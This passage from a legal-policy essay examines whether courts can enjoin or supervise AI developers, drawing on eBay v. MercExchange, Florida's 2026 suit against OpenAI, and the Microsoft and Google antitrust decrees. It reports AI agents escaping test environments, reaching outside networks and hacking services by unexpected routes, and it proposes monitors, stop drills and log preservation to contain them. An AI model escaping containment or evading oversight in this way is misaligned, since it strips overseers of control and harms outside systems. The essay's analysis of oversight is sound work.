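A plaintiff who wins a case must still pass a four-part test to get a permanent injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a jury had found that eBay infringed a small company's patent, and an appeals court held that an injunction should normally follow. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a plaintiff must show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money would not make up for it, that the balance of hardship between the two sides favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the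 public interest. The Court said it had taken the same approach in copyright cases.

Four justices added that money may be enough when the patented invention is a small part of a product and its owner is using the threat of an injunction as leverage in negotiations. A novelist whose book was one of millions in a training set is in much the same position. Destroying the model would cost its developer billions and take it away from everyone who uses it, while giving the novelist little that a payment could not. It would also harm the many businesses that build on somebody else's base model, as part of what Lee and her co-authors call a supply chain.

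The objection to relying on money alone is that a company can use an author's work without giving them the chance to refuse, then pay later. A developer that expects a moderate bill has a strong incentive to go ahead. This seems to be a strong argument for damages well above the normal price of a licence, but a weaker one for destroying a model, unless illicit material makes up most of the model or the company has already ignored a narrower order.

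Injunctions are even harder to win before trial. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show more than a "possibility" of irreparable harm to get a preliminary injunction. A judge who shuts down a product before trial also risks being wrong about who should win.

Free speech is another constraint, because American courts are very reluctant to ban speech in advance. They have not settled how far that protection covers a chatbot's answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Even if the output is not protected, users have their own interest in reading and writing with the tool.

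Brazil's block on X shows how widely a drastic order can affect those users. A journalist could face a R$50,000 fine for using a VPN to read posts. Human Rights Watch criticised Musk for cutting content moderation staff and Moraes for not discussing users' rights in his leaked decisions. Moraes had also ordered X to suspend whole accounts indefinitely rather than remove individual posts. According to a joint declaration by the region's human rights commission, cited in the Inter-American Law Review, blocking an entire platform is an extreme measure and must meet strict legal requirements.

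In Moraes's defence, he had tried fines, threats and frozen accounts first, and X had announced that it would not obey. If the court had given up then, every other platform would have learned that it could defy the court too. The fine on ordinary VPN users is much harder to defend, since they had broken no order before he made one against them.

The harm from a shutdown can also outlast it. After the 2010 drilling suspension in the Gulf of Mexico, rigs left the area, and Perez cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 lost jobs. Some of that damage must have come from the oil spill.

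Regulators have found ways to stop a dangerous product without destroying it. The US aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and let it fly again only after airlines had made specified changes to each aircraft. It set no date for the return, so Boeing gained nothing by waiting. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars over its Autosteer feature and sent them a software update, and no car had to leave the road. A judge could similarly suspend one feature of an AI model until the company showed, in tests its opponent could repeat, that it had fixed the problem. The company would lose money for every day it delayed, and its users would keep the rest of the product.

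## Could a court supervise an AI company for years?

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. That would be a much larger job for a judge than suspending one feature until its maker repairs it. If the judge granted the order, somebody would have to decide what counts as a guardrail, who counts as independent, and whether each new model passes, for as long as OpenAI kept building models.

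### Six months of Florida v. OpenAI

Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), his ten claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and he seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), he accused the company of ignoring safety warnings and marketing ChatGPT to children. The court order he wanted then was fairly narrow. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) mentions a ban on collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, among other changes.

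OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. The company argued that the complaint raised questions of federal law because it referred to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida replied on 10 July that it was suing only under its own law, and it asked for its legal costs. Its lawyers called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026). Cannon agreed that she had no jurisdiction, and by 10 September the case was being returned to state court, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026).

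The dispute over which court should hear the case lasted at least two months after Florida's motion. About 100 days after Uthmeier filed the case, it was back in the court where it began. In that time, no judge considered whether ChatGPT was harming anyone. OpenAI is not to blame for all of the delay, since Uthmeier could have asked for an injunction on the day he sued.

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for what Florida calls a temporary injunction. By then his demands had grown considerably. *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Besides the halt on new models without independent guardrails, Uthmeier wants the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety and accuracy, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention. He also objects to its human-like manner, including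 its use of the first person.

Most of the new evidence came from incidents over the summer. Florida's lawyers cite the break-in at Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal. They also cite an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by AI models. Walker and Lotz (2026) point out in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

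OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that developing AI safely "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". He said the company would work with Florida on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI had recently announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Uthmeier's lawyers tried to use the company's caution against it, writing that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

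They are partly right. When Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for outside evaluators inside the laboratories and checkpoints for all developers, Altman endorsed the idea the same day and committed OpenAI to the evaluators, as Perez records. But Altman did not agree to let a county judge decide when OpenAI could train a model while other developers faced no such limit.

Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation. No ruling seems to have become public by early December, more than two months after Uthmeier filed the motion.

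He has advantages over a private plaintiff. Florida courts often presume irreparable harm when the state enforces its own statutes, and the state's consumer protection law already lets a judge appoint a special magistrate or a receiver. But an injunction in Florida must describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, much as in federal court, and "independent guardrails" does not describe an act. According to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025), Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who later held Apple in contempt, criticised Elon Musk's filings as vague and broad when he asked her to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company.

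The request also fits the lawsuit badly. Uthmeier sued over what OpenAI told Floridians and how it treated their children. Those complaints would justify a ban on misleading safety claims, but less clearly a ban on building models in California. In two antitrust cases, the nearest precedents for supervising an AI company, federal judges faced similar questions about how far a remedy could go.

### Microsoft's committee, 2002 to 2011

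The federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. The trial judge ordered the company to split in two. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but threw out the break-up order, partly because the judge had heard no evidence about remedies and had not adequately explained his choice. Microsoft then settled with the Justice Department and nine states, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered the final decree in November 2002.

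Some of the terms simply banned conduct, such as punishing computer makers for promoting rival software. A harder term required Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows computers used to exchange data with Microsoft's servers, so that competitors could build servers that worked equally well with Windows.

To check all this, the decree created a technical committee of three software experts. The plaintiffs picked one, Microsoft picked another, and those two picked the third. They had offices at Microsoft and a staff of engineers, all at the company's expense. They could read source code, inspect documents, interview employees and receive complaints from competitors, and they reported to the plaintiffs every six months. But they could not testify in court, and nobody could use their findings as evidence, so the plaintiffs had to prove a breach some other way if they wanted to enforce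 the decree.

The committee's engineers tested Microsoft's documentation of the protocols by trying to write software from it, and they kept finding errors. In 2006, more than three years into a five-year decree, Microsoft agreed to rewrite the documentation. In a 2007 study, William Page and Seldon Childers judged this part of the decree by far the most difficult to implement. Early in 2008 the judge extended the decree by two years, citing "extreme and unforeseen delay" with the documentation, but said this was not meant as a punishment. Microsoft later agreed to another 18 months, and supervision ended in May 2011, after eight and a half years.

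Some disputes ended faster because a committee and a judge were already in place. When Google complained that Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's own desktop search, Microsoft agreed in 2007, without a new lawsuit, to change Vista.

The decree's effect on competition is much harder to judge. The Justice Department credited the decree with protecting companies that made browsers and other rival software. Critics replied that Windows still ran on about nine in ten personal computers, and that the real competition had come from the web and phones. Both could be right, since Microsoft might have treated the early web companies much worse without court supervision.

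### Google's committee and the Gemini app

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, mainly through deals that made it the default on phones and browsers. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. Mehta refused in September 2025, writing that the plaintiffs had "overreached", because Google had not used Chrome to carry out the illegal restraints. He barred exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. His later terms limited default deals to a year, and the judgment runs for six years.

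The case began in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Mehta wrote that generative AI "changed the course of this case", and he applied the ban on exclusive deals to Google's Gemini app as well as to search. A federal judge therefore already supervises part of how a leading developer distributes its AI. The judgment does not govern how Google trains Gemini or the content of its answers.

Mehta also set up a technical committee of experts in fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence, economics and data privacy. They can see Google's source code and algorithms under a confidentiality agreement, and they advise on how to protect users' privacy when Google shares its data. Members cannot have worked for Google in the six months before they serve, and they cannot work there for a year afterwards. Google appealed in January 2026, and the plaintiffs filed their own appeal soon after.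 It is too early to say how well the committee works.

In both cases the judges first determined what the company had done wrong, then chose a remedy that closely matched it. Florida is asking for the broadest part of its remedy before a trial.

### One rule or a whole institution

A judge can forbid a particular harm or try to reform the organisation that keeps causing it. Caputo's history of how judges oversee government agencies is useful for this choice, though it is not about injunctions. He argues that since 1887, judges who could not follow an agency's technical work have asked it for records and reasons instead. Each new layer of procedure made some decisions easier to review but the whole agency harder to understand. For example, a recent change to one number, the US limit on fine-particle pollution, took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

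A structural injunction can grow in the same way, as the decree over New York's jails did with its hundreds of provisions. Caputo distinguishes between understanding the reasons for a decision and knowing who is responsible for it. For a targeted order, a judge mostly needs to know who is responsible. The Amsterdam judge could ban Grok from generating undressed images of people without learning why the model produced them. Under a structural order, the judge must also understand the company's reasons, which takes far more work.

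Most of what Uthmeier wants needs only targeted orders. A judge could forbid OpenAI to collect young children's data or to make specific false claims about safety, and Florida's investigators could check both from outside. Incidents with escaped agents would be harder to prevent this way. They happened inside the company or in its tests, sometimes before any release, and nobody could have listed the forbidden acts in advance, because the agents found routes their developers had not expected. If any part of an AI company's work justifies years of supervision, it is probably this one.

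### What an order would have to contain

An order limited to that problem might set a few duties that a monitor can measure. The examples below are only illustrative, and a judge would need expert evidence to choose the numbers.

| Duty | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep agents inside their test environment | Number that reach an outside network | Network logs copied to the monitor as the company creates them |
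| Report escapes | Hours from discovery to report | The same logs, and interviews with staff |
| Be able to stop every running agent | Time taken in an unannounced drill | Drill records, and the cloud provider's own records |
| Test each model before release | Failure rate on agreed tests | Raw results, part of which the monitor repeats |

Perez surveyed forty laws, codes and other instruments on AI and found binding duties to stop a system in only seven. None of the seven fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system could start again. The order should therefore specify all three. Agents can run on several companies' machines at once, so a drill that stops only the copies on the developer's own servers would not show that the company could stop them all. The company should also have to preserve the logs before it changes anything, since engineers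 who repair a system in a hurry can destroy the record of what went wrong.

The judge should appoint a small team of engineers as the monitor, and the company should pay them. They would need access to the models with the filters switched off, access to the logs, and permission to interview staff without a manager present. The logs should reach them automatically, so that they don't depend on the company for information as the Rikers monitor depended on the jails. Unlike Microsoft's committee, the team should also be able to testify.

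The review schedule has to fit the pace of releases. If a developer releases a model every six weeks and a full review takes 30 days, one team would spend about 260 days a year on almost nine reviews and have little time left for drills or investigations. As in Caputo's proposal for agencies, a judge could require a full review only when a model crosses a threshold set in advance, such as a large increase in computing power or a new ability to act on the internet. Smaller updates would go through automatic tests. The company would have a reason to describe every update as small, so the monitor should be able to overrule it, with a quick appeal to the judge.

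If the company fails a review, the simplest consequence is that it cannot release the model. The delay costs it money, as it did for Boeing. For hidden failures, such as an unreported escape, the order would also need a growing, uncapped daily penalty. A long extension of the order should be available too, though that did not worry Microsoft much.

A court should plan the end of supervision as carefully as the beginning. The Texas prison case lasted thirty years, while Congress let other prison orders lapse unless prisoners could prove their case again. An AI order could release the company from each duty separately, for example after twelve months of good results that include at least one major new model, and could expire entirely after five years unless the plaintiff proved that a serious problem remained. After the June directive, Anthropic restored access in steps over a few days, which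 is a small example of a staged ending.

### Testing the objections

The oldest objection is that judges do not understand technology, but a court can hire people who do. In 1998, in an earlier dispute over Microsoft's browser, the appeals court in Washington warned of the "undesirability of having courts oversee product design". It also overturned the trial judge's appointment of a law professor, Lawrence Lessig, as special master, because the judge had handed him too much of the case. Yet within a few years a committee was reading Microsoft's source code, and it found the faults. But the committee could not make Microsoft produce good documentation quickly, and California's judge had the same trouble getting enough psychiatrists hired.

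A more serious problem is that technology can change faster than a court can respond. By the time Microsoft had documented its protocols properly, customers were moving to phones. Mehta did better by covering the Gemini app, but only because the new technology arrived before he wrote the order, and he called predicting the future "not exactly a judge's forte". An order based on duties such as containing agents should last longer than one based on a named product, though a new kind of system could still make its tests useless. Either side would then have to ask the judge to change the tests, and the order should keep the old ones in force until the judge decides.

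Free speech affects some of Uthmeier's requests much more than others. The Microsoft and Google decrees dealt with contracts, data and interfaces, so they are no guide to an order about how a chatbot talks to its users. In 2024 the Supreme Court, in a case involving Florida's social media law, treated a platform's choices about what to show people as protected expression. It left open the case of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, which is perhaps the closest thing to a chatbot that prolongs conversations. OpenAI is already arguing over speech elsewhere in Florida, where a woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has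 asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product.

Court orders against an AI company can affect its users' rights. When a San Francisco judge kept an alleged stalker's account locked, *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) raised the question of whether a court could similarly cut off someone's Gmail, and noted that the man was not a party to the case and could not defend his speech rights. Florida's request to keep every minor off ChatGPT raises that question for far more people, while a duty to keep agents inside a test environment hardly raises it.

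OpenAI's reply that rules should apply to the whole industry is a fair complaint about competition. The precedents don't resolve it, because Microsoft and Google were monopolists and the judges meant the orders to help their competitors. A safety order that slowed only OpenAI would send some of its users and engineers to companies under no supervision, and the public might be no safer. The order would do the least harm if it required practices that other careful developers already follow. Halting new models would do more damage than any other order, because rivals would keep training.

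A judge also needs allies, as the desegregation cases showed, and federal support for controlling AI developers is weak. In his June 2026 order on advanced AI, President Trump expressly declined to authorise mandatory approval of new models. The Microsoft case is more encouraging for Florida, because it showed that state attorneys general can continue a case without federal support. The Justice Department gave up on a break-up after a change of president, and in 2007 it opposed a longer decree. The states asked for five more years anyway, and got two. But state attorneys general are elected politicians too, and a successor to Uthmeier could settle on weak terms.

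### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, whether or not the company had lost a lawsuit. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In November, he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would add mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

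Unlike an injunction, a law of this kind would cover every frontier developer, which meets OpenAI's complaint, and would let evaluators start before anyone had suffered harm. A judge has to wait for a plaintiff, and Florida took more than three months to get its case to the right court and ask for an order. But Congress has not passed such a law, and Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, had called the plan "regulatory capture". He has a reason to be suspicious when the largest companies help to write their own rules. Evaluators could still be useful, whatever the companies' reasons for wanting them, if the law lets somebody other than the companies choose them.

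Until a law passes, the evaluators depend on companies' promises. A company can choose friendly evaluators, limit what they see, or end the arrangement when a competitor pulls ahead, and no court could hold it in contempt. The paid assessors who approved Facebook's privacy controls worked under a legal order and still missed the problem.

A settlement could combine the two approaches sooner. Altman has already promised to admit evaluators, and Uthmeier says OpenAI has asked for restraint. A consent decree could make Altman's promise binding by adding duties, deadlines and penalties, much as Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers obliged it to keep its existing lyric filters. OpenAI would avoid a trial and the risk of a total halt. Uthmeier would give up his broadest demand and get access to evidence that he would otherwise have to fight for. However, OpenAI might agree only to what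 it already does. New York City agreed to nearly everything its monitor proposed and then failed to do it, so the terms would have to let the evaluators report directly to the judge and let the judge act on their reports.
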